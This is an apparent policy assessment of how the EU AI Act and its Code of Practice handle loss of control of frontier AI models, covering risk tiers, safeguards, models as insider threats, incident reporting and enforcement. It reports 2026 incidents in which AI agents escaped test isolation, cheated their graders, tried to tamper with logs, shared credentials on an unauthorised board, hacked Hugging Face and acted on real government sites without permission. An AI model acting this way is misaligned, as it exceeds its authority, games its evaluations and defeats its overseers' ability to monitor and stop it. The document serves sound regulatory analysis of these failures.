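| Company | Closest threshold to loss of control | Numbers | What the company says it will do |
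|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading control | None | Not deploy the model unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and awareness that might significantly undermine human control | None | Reduce the risk before release or high-risk internal use, or judge that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies |
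| Anthropic (voluntary policy) | AI could replace its research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Up to five times the cost; twice the pace | Log and analyse critical AI development work, assess the model's behaviour, and publish a report with outside review |

The three thresholds measure different things, so an assessor cannot use them to rank the companies by strictness. A model might reach Google's threshold long before Anthropic's.

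METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sets out more precise tiers in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based largely on the Code. A model reaches one of the loss-of-control tiers if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Before using such a model in-house, the company would have to restrict the model's opportunities for sabotage and test the restrictions. A governance board and an outside organisation would also have to approve the company's argument that the model was safe.

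METR points out that the Code does not prescribe these tiers. They also go out of date quickly. A company whose model has passed the eight-hour mark since August 2025 would need a higher tier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Numbers make a framework easier to check, but a precise score on a poor benchmark would be no better than OpenAI's descriptions.

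### Should a regulator set the limit?

In aviation, the regulator does. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", and its guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure. The reasoning starts from experience. Older aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and systems failures caused about a tenth of them, which gives one in ten million. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides the risk equally among them:

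10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

A manufacturer whose new aircraft would fail the limit cannot choose a looser one. It can argue about whether its design meets the limit, but everyone uses the same limit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the AI companies usually define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, as a proxy for risk, whereas the aviation figure expresses the likelihood of harm directly.

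There is a good case for leaving the thresholds to providers, at least for now. Regulators could derive the aviation figure because they had data from millions of flight hours, and nobody has a comparable record for loss of control. A limit of one in a billion would be meaningless if no one could tell whether a model met it. A limit based on a particular test would be easier to apply, but providers might train their models to stay just under it, and the test could be obsolete within a year. Providers also know their models best. If each has to propose and defend its own tiers, the regulator can learn from several approaches before it settles on one.

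However, the company that sets the limit on acceptable risk also makes money if its model stays below it, which gives the company a reason to set the limit high. Competition adds to that pressure. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For that reason, its voluntary policy does not commit it unconditionally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. The Code has no such exception, so a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has to stop, whatever its rivals do. But a signatory that worries about its rivals can avoid that finding by choosing a higher limit.

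Many companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. For misuse, Google DeepMind considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, in which case releasing another probably adds little risk. This makes some sense for instructions that anyone can already get elsewhere, but much less for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model can still do harm even if one already exists.

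On balance, the EU was right not to put a number on acceptable risk in the Code in 2025, but it should not leave that decision entirely to companies for much longer. The AI Office could publish a few minimum tiers for loss of control and let companies depart from them if they explain why. For example, a company might have to halt if a model copied itself out of a realistic test environment even once without authorisation, unless the company could show that its safeguards would have stopped the copy in practice. Nobody would need to calculate the probability of a disaster to apply this rule. Anthropic itself thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

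### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code has a lighter procedure for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. Besides the exemptions from outside evaluation, the company does not have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. It still has to identify the risks, test the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

The older model, called a "safe reference model" in the Code, must either have gone through the full procedure, with a Model Report to the AI Office, or predate the Code. In both cases, the company must know the model well enough to make the comparison and have no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know its own models well enough, but it can use a competitor's model only if it has all the information it would need for a full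 assessment, including the model's parameters.

The Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models on the market when they finished the Code, so any of these could in principle be a reference model. The argument for accepting models that predate the Code is that people had used them widely without losing control of them, and that fully reassessing every minor release would waste time. But the absence of a disaster is fairly weak evidence of safety. Better tools and software may also let a model from early 2025 do more now than it could when it came out.

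The Code also lets a company disregard minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk. It seems that a model approved in this way could become the reference for the next one. If each new model scored two points higher than the last on a replication test, the fifth new model would be ten points above the original, which is company A's entire safety margin. The AI Office can guard against this by asking companies to compare each model with the first in the series as well as the one before it.

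If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the steps that it skipped. That is a long time if the model lost its status because of new evidence that it could escape control. Still, the exemption mostly helps with smaller and cheaper models, and it probably matters less each year for loss of control, because a company's strongest new model will normally be much more capable than anything from mid-2025.

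### Safety measures

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The Code gives eight examples, all optional. Several, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, mainly address misuse. Others are more useful for preventing loss of control. A company can remove training data that might teach a model to disguise its reasoning, monitor what the model does, release it to a few vetted users first, or develop defences against a model that tries to disable its other safeguards.

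Surprisingly, none of the Code's example safeguards is a reliable way to shut a model down, and no measure requires a company to practise doing so. The AI Office could argue that any "appropriate" set of safeguards includes a shutdown procedure, and a court might well agree. It would be simpler to add this procedure to the Code, along with a requirement to test how long a shutdown takes when many copies of the model are running.

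A company must test the safeguards on which its decision depends. Appendix 3.3 requires it to find out whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. It must also describe their limitations in its Model Report. One example in the Code is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

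This requirement matters because a safeguard can improve test results without making the model safer. If a company trains a model until it stops expressing a wish to avoid shutdown, the model may still have the wish. An assessor should ask which safeguards would still work if the company were wrong about the model's intentions. Unlike training the model to behave well, restricting what it can access would still work in that case.

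### The model as a possible insider

The main purpose of Commitment 6, on security, is to prevent theft or unauthorised release of a model's parameters, since anyone who has them can run the model without the company's controls. The company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand.

The goal has to include outside attackers with roughly the strength of ten experienced professionals. The Code assumes they have several months, up to EUR 1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This describes a capable criminal group. A hostile intelligence service could spend far more, but a company has to prepare for one only if it counts as another "expected" attacker. It is hard to see how a company with one of the world's most advanced models could claim not to expect such an attacker.

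The goal also has to cover insiders, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the glossary counts AI models among them. A model that copies its own parameters out of secure storage is in the same category as a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy. This is one of the best ideas in the Code, because a model used inside a company may have passwords, access to the company's software and the trust of staff, so defences against outsiders will not stop it.

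Appendix 4.4 lists background checks and training for staff, isolated environments for models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Other parts of the appendix call for a register of every stored copy of the parameters, encryption, strict limits on which people and programs can access them, and limits on how fast data can leave. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

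The Code specifies a team size and a budget for outside attackers but nothing comparable for a model acting as an insider. For that threat, it only requires the company to take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. This flexibility means that the defences should improve as the models do, but it also leaves each company to guess how strong an opponent its own model would be. Thousands of copies running continuously could put in far more hours than ten people could in a few months.

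The Code's provisions for checking these defences are also written with people in mind. For insider threats, the listed check is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which a company can hardly carry out on a model. General exercises in which testers attack the company's systems could use an AI model as the attacker, but the Code doesn't expressly require this. A written promise of isolation is not enough. Two months before two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test, the company's framework already stated that it ran models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default.

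Models less capable than at least one openly downloadable model are exempt from all of Commitment 6. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model for free. The exemption is harder to justify when the model itself is the insider threat, because an escaped model might have worse tendencies than the open one and might take the company's passwords or secrets. The exemption also covers more models as the best open ones improve. A company that relied on it would still have to put appropriate safety measures in place under Commitment 5, which could include isolation. Article 55 of the Act has no such exemption from its duty of adequate cybersecurity, so the AI Office could still try to insist on basic protection.

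### Who in the company can say no

All of this depends on people inside the company being willing and able to delay a valuable product. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: overseeing it, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate.

The Code presumes that a company complies if it divides responsibility for risk in a particular way. A board committee or other independent body oversees the risk. The executives who run research and products also manage the resulting risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this process and must not be in charge of research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks the whole arrangement and informs the board. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

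Keeping the risk officer separate from the product team is a real safeguard, but the Code does not give the risk officer a veto. The executive who wants to release the model could hear the objections and release it anyway, as long as the company recorded how it reached the decision. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' public documents.

The companies' frameworks do little to fill this gap. OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. That gives the AI Office someone in Europe to question, but a subsidiary's board seems unlikely to block a release that the parent company wants. The GovAI reviewer similarly criticizes *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for not identifying who can stop a deployment or what happens when people inside the company disagree.

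The EU has begun to give more guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses Commitment 8 and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on how companies divide the four responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The report cannot add duties to the Code, but the checklist should help different assessors reach the same view of a company's organisation. A similar checklist for risk tiers would be even more useful.

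Commitment 8 also requires companies to give those responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and to have a "healthy risk culture". Some of the Code's indicators of that culture are concrete enough for an assessor to check, such as whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, whether the company acts on internal reports, and whether it has punished anyone for going to the authorities.

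### The EU's grade on decisions and safeguards

The EU's grade on this check is *partly met*. Signatories must decide whether the risk of losing control is acceptable, justify their decision to a public authority, and add safeguards or stop if the risk is unacceptable. But a company can choose a limit that its model is unlikely to reach, and can change that limit later. Article 55 does not expressly require providers that have not signed to set risk tiers or to stop.

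The AI Office also gets involved late, normally receiving the Model Report only when the model goes on sale. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must include the most important part, the reasons for proceeding. The company does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can act against a dangerous model afterwards, but that may be too late to prevent loss of control.

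To be graded *met*, the EU would need to require every provider in scope to stop when the risk of losing control is unacceptable, and to establish minimum tiers that companies could not set aside without the AI Office's agreement. The AI Office should also see the justification a few weeks before release. The EU would not need a full licensing system or a numerical limit like aviation's. Another state could adopt the same requirements without a market the size of the EU's if it had developers on its territory and a few people able to judge their arguments.

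## Checking that incidents reach the regulator

Companies that sign the Code have between 2 and 15 days to tell the AI Office about a serious incident. These deadlines are among the clearest parts of the EU rules, but most of them apply only after someone or something has been harmed. If a model escapes its operators' control without harming anyone, it is doubtful whether the company has to report the escape. Several models did roughly this in 2026, so there are real cases for assessing the reporting duty.

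### What a company must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
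- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not include losing control of a model, and it covers a cyber-attack only if the attack causes one of the listed harms. Commitment 9 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for the first report on each kind of incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
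|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A model that copies out its own weights, or parameters, has in effect copied itself. This is the only entry that deals directly with loss of control. The Code's glossary also counts access alone to the weights in secure storage, so a company shouldn't wait to report until it knows whether the weights were copied.

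The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company cannot wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because a reasonable likelihood is enough. But a company with poor monitoring gets more time, since it learns of its model's involvement later. The Code limits this advantage by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them.

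The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. If a company learns of a breach on 1 March and resolves it on 10 May, its first report is due by 6 March, its updates by 3 April and 1 May, and its final report by 9 July.

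The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. It mentions them only in the last item required in a serious incident report, which covers patterns the company has noticed while monitoring a model on the market. The company has to include these patterns if it can reasonably assume that they are connected to the incident. It might therefore tell the AI Office about ten near misses only after an eleventh event has done damage, when it is too late to prevent it.

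The deadline for cybersecurity breaches also has a legal weakness. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing ones, and the Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused none of the listed harms.

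### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyber-attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research model of similar size that only a few OpenAI staff used. The research model did most of the damage. Both ran as agents, with some safeguards turned off so that the test would show their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

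They reached the internet on 8 July and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its production servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that at least one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The attack was also pointless, because most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating and wrongly thought the scoring program would check their method as well.

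METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering should worry a regulator, because incident reports depend on accurate logs. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

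The investigation was limited in time and scope. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. It had also alerted the authorities, according to IAPP. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

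On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged odd activity on the company's systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

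OpenAI (2026) at first called the research model "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The difference affects whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had done so "bilaterally" before their incidents became public.

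### Applying the five-day deadline

OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. If the official was right, the AI Office knew by 21 July, four days before the deadline. An informal warning might not contain everything the Code requires, and the date of the formal report doesn't seem to be public. But based on the known dates, OpenAI probably met the deadline for the main incident.

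The harder question is whether it should have reported something earlier, because its staff had seen several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI knew | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | About 31 May |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to agents in a cyber-attack test and let the test continue | 2 July |
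| 5 July | Staff found an administrator-level compromise of an internal software service | 10 July |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the breach of Hugging Face | 25 July |

OpenAI was not clearly required to report the first three events, because the agents had broken rules on its own systems and, as far as it knew, had harmed nobody outside the company. But if the compromise that staff found on 5 July was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Office could hardly have stopped the agents in a day, but it could have asked why OpenAI had restarted its cyber-attack tests on 7 July.

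The warning in May also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. One team had seen the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the compromise in July did not know about it or understand what it meant. Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the "Signatory" becomes aware, but the Code does not specify which employee has to know. A company could therefore gain time by failing to pass bad news to its leaders. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

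Even a report that met the five-day deadline would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the break-in took only three days. Such reports can help the authorities warn other possible victims and prevent a repeat, but stopping fast-moving agents is up to the company that runs them.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 analysis for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and Küsters reads the reporting duty as applying only to models that have been placed on the market. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Küsters finds no clear channel for reporting it to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If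 We're Lucky*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree with Küsters about this breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

Considering the two models separately resolves much of the disagreement. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI therefore has to report serious incidents involving it, even in internal tests. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, but the Code's glossary treats versions with few or no safeguards as the same model.

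One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a different dataset. OpenAI could argue that the model's part was too small to count as a serious breach. That argument seems weak because the Code covers breaches that a model's involvement led to even indirectly, and GPT-5.6 agents also used the message board where the agents shared stolen credentials.

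Küsters has the better argument about the research model. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include development, but only for models that the Act covers, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one. The research model did most of the damage, but if it had acted alone, OpenAI could have kept quiet and had a respectable legal defence. The AI Office's right to hear about the breach may therefore have depended on OpenAI happening to test a commercial model at the same time. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover technology still in testing.

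The other dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury or other listed harm. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classes the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, but that entry is machine-written. The Act also requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, which is hard to argue here because Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days. Serious harm to property is more plausible if the stolen data and the cost of repairs count.

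OpenAI has signed the Code, so the deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies much more clearly. The breach was probably reportable, but only because one of the models was on sale and OpenAI was a signatory.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tips for getting round their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers revealed this on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters had already established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

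This was a loss of control under the Code's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies to such behaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had handled the wiki incident as misalignment and the Hugging Face incident under its procedure for security incidents. If a company sorts incidents this way, the staff who know the reporting deadlines may never hear about its models' strangest behaviour.

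News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that it had. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that it had not. The disagreement may have arisen because the spokesperson's quoted words, "We have indeed received an incident report", do not name the incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time, because the Commission has not disclosed when it received the report.

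Euractiv's account of the RubyGems case is clearer. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

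If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the event was a near miss, as the researchers say, the Code set no deadline for reporting it. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly. That is a fair inference from OpenAI's conduct, but the text of the Act allows a narrow reading. The AI Office cannot easily tell which account is correct without the agents' logs, which OpenAI has.

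### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). According to the official quoted on 31 July, Anthropic had also informed the Commission before going public. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth break-in and published an assessment of all four.

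The Code's reporting deadline did little to uncover these incidents, because the countdown starts only when a company knows its model was involved. Anthropic did not know until it looked, and it seems to have looked because of an embarrassing failure at another company. The Code requires signatories to keep track of incidents, but it does not clearly require them to search old test records when a competitor discovers a new kind of failure. The AI Office could reasonably ask every signatory to do such a search after an incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

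*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised, so it isn't obvious that any of the Code's deadlines would apply. But a regulator would surely want to know that a model had acted on a real government website without permission and that nobody had stopped it for months.

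These disclosures were useful, but Anthropic made them largely by choice. The AI Office later decided that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered too little about the summer's break-ins, and it asked them for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

### If the companies had stayed silent

A reporting duty is useful to the extent that it gives a regulator information it would not otherwise have had. Based on what is now public, the AI Office would probably have learned something about most of the incidents without the companies' help, but often late and without the most useful details.

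| Incident | Who else could have revealed it | What would probably have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which had already gone public | The warnings in May, June and early July, and which models took part |
| German wiki | Researchers, who found the messages | What the agents' tasks were, and when OpenAI's leaders found out |
| RubyGems | Researchers | Whether the agents tried to exploit a security flaw |
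| Anthropic's break-ins | Perhaps the affected organisations, if they had noticed | Possibly everything |

Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, because it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. But it could not have known that OpenAI's agents had been breaking their restrictions for two months.

Outsiders can notice a model only when it leaves traces on their systems. The early stages of a loss of control, when a regulator could help most, usually happen inside the company. The EU's reporting duty is weakest then, because nobody outside has been harmed yet and the model may not be on the market. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the publicly known cases are probably not the only ones.

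Governments outside Europe have the same problem. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

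Under the law of due diligence, a state that learns of a danger to other states should warn them. Commitment 9 covers reports to the AI Office and to national authorities but has no procedure for passing a warning to a government outside the EU. Confidentiality rules protect the information that companies submit, which could make the AI Office slower to share it.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data companies must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Küsters draws a similar lesson from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents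 on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

The main objection is that if companies had to report every odd action, the AI Office would receive so many reports that it might miss the one that mattered. Companies run huge numbers of tests, many of them designed to tempt models into misbehaving, and agents cheat on them fairly often. Küsters mentions a related difficulty inside the companies, where a warning sign that turns up across millions of test runs is useless as an alarm. A vague duty could also discourage companies from looking too closely at their own records.

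A narrow reporting trigger would avoid most of these problems. The AI Office could require a short report whenever a model, without authorisation, reaches a system outside its test environment, gains administrator rights over the company's infrastructure, or prevents staff from stopping it. A company can check its logs for these events, and two assessors would usually agree on whether one had happened. The rule would have required reports of the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in late May and the compromise in early July, before Hugging Face came to any harm. It would also have covered the wiki and the visa forms. It would not need to cover a model that tries to cheat and fails inside a sealed test.

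Independent investigation also matters, because a company that defines an incident decides which of its own mistakes to leave out. METR and Redwood's work was much better than nothing, but OpenAI chose the period they examined, so most of the missed warnings were not their focus. An investigator appointed by the AI Office could have started in May.

### The EU's grade on reporting

The EU's grade on reporting is *partly met*. Every provider in scope has a binding duty to report serious incidents, and signatories have short, specific deadlines that an assessor can check against a calendar. OpenAI seems to have met the deadline for the Hugging Face incident. Another state could copy the deadlines without a large market or a big regulator if it had the power to demand reports from developers on its territory.

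But a company can lose control of a model and lawfully not report it if nobody has been harmed or if the model was never meant for sale. To earn *met*, the EU would have to require companies to report specified near misses within days and apply the reporting duty to unreleased models from the start of training. The Commission could add the near misses through guidance and a revised Code, at least for signatories, but covering models that never reach the market would probably take an amendment to the Act. The Commission should also publish the date of each report, even if the contents stay confidential, so outsiders can check whether companies meet their deadlines.

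## Checking that the state can enforce the rules

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models, order safeguards, have models taken off the EU market and impose fines. In the first four months it seems to have used only its power to demand documents. The unit that would do the testing has fewer than half the staff that the Code's drafters wanted.

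### The Code's legal weight

The Act does not support some commentators' claim that following the Code gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator must treat the company as complying with the Act unless there is good evidence that it isn't. Under Article 55(2), as euaiact.com reproduces it, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. The next sentence gives the presumption to providers that comply with a harmonised standard. If codes had the same effect, the different wording would be unnecessary. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same distinction, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge also concludes that the Code brings no presumption.

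Article 56 does not change this. The 2024 text, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision) and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission doesn't seem to have done so. On 1 August 2025 it published only an opinion that the Code was adequate, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission may since have lost the power to approve codes. An online copy of *Article 56* that appears to include the July 2026 amendment still has the Commission assess codes but no longer mentions approving them.

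No provider can currently get the presumption, because the EU has not requested a harmonised standard for these models, as Bisconti and colleagues point out. A signatory therefore offers its adherence to the Code as evidence, which the AI Office can reject as insufficient. This is probably better for preventing loss of control, because the Code lets companies choose their own risk limits. If adherence carried the presumption, a company could choose a very lax limit and the AI Office would have to prove that the limit was unlawful.

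The Code has no penalties of its own. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Commission may count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine, but it can only fine a company for breaching the Act. If a signatory reported a serious cybersecurity breach on the eighth day, missing the Code's five-day deadline, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken Article 55's duty to report "without undue delay". The Code's deadline would only be evidence of what counts as undue.

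A company that does not sign the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same four duties. The Act does not describe these means. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the AI Office's first requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. If this is right, the AI Office already uses the Code as its benchmark for companies that did not sign it, though they could challenge this in court.

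### Who has signed and who has refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small or specialised firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety commitments matter for only a handful of companies. The list originally had about 26 names, according to Kroet (2025), and the Commission does not explain why it is now shorter.

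Meta has refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path" on AI. TechInformed reports that xAI accused the EU of "overreach" in the chapters it rejected. The major Chinese developers have not signed the Code.

These refusals are weak evidence that the safety measures are unworkable. Meta complained about harm to innovation in general, and xAI accepted the safety chapter even though it disliked the rest. However, if Meta or a Chinese company offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must follow the Act but has not committed to the Code's definition of loss of control or its deadlines.

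The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The accusation has some merit, because companies that sign can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which puts pressure on the rest. But Meta was able to refuse, and companies that refuse have the same legal duties as those that sign. The American complaint is more persuasive as an objection to the Act's reach over foreign companies than as an objection to the Code. It also shows that American companies' signatures do not mean the US government accepts the Code.

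### What the Commission can do

WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm blog, lists five powers that the Commission has held since 2 August.

| Power | What the Commission can do with it | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk | None |
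| Market restriction | In serious cases, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions with a company's experts, and to use its formal powers if those fail. If a company ignores a first formal request, the Commission can issue a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that as well, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An uncooperative company could use these steps to gain some time.

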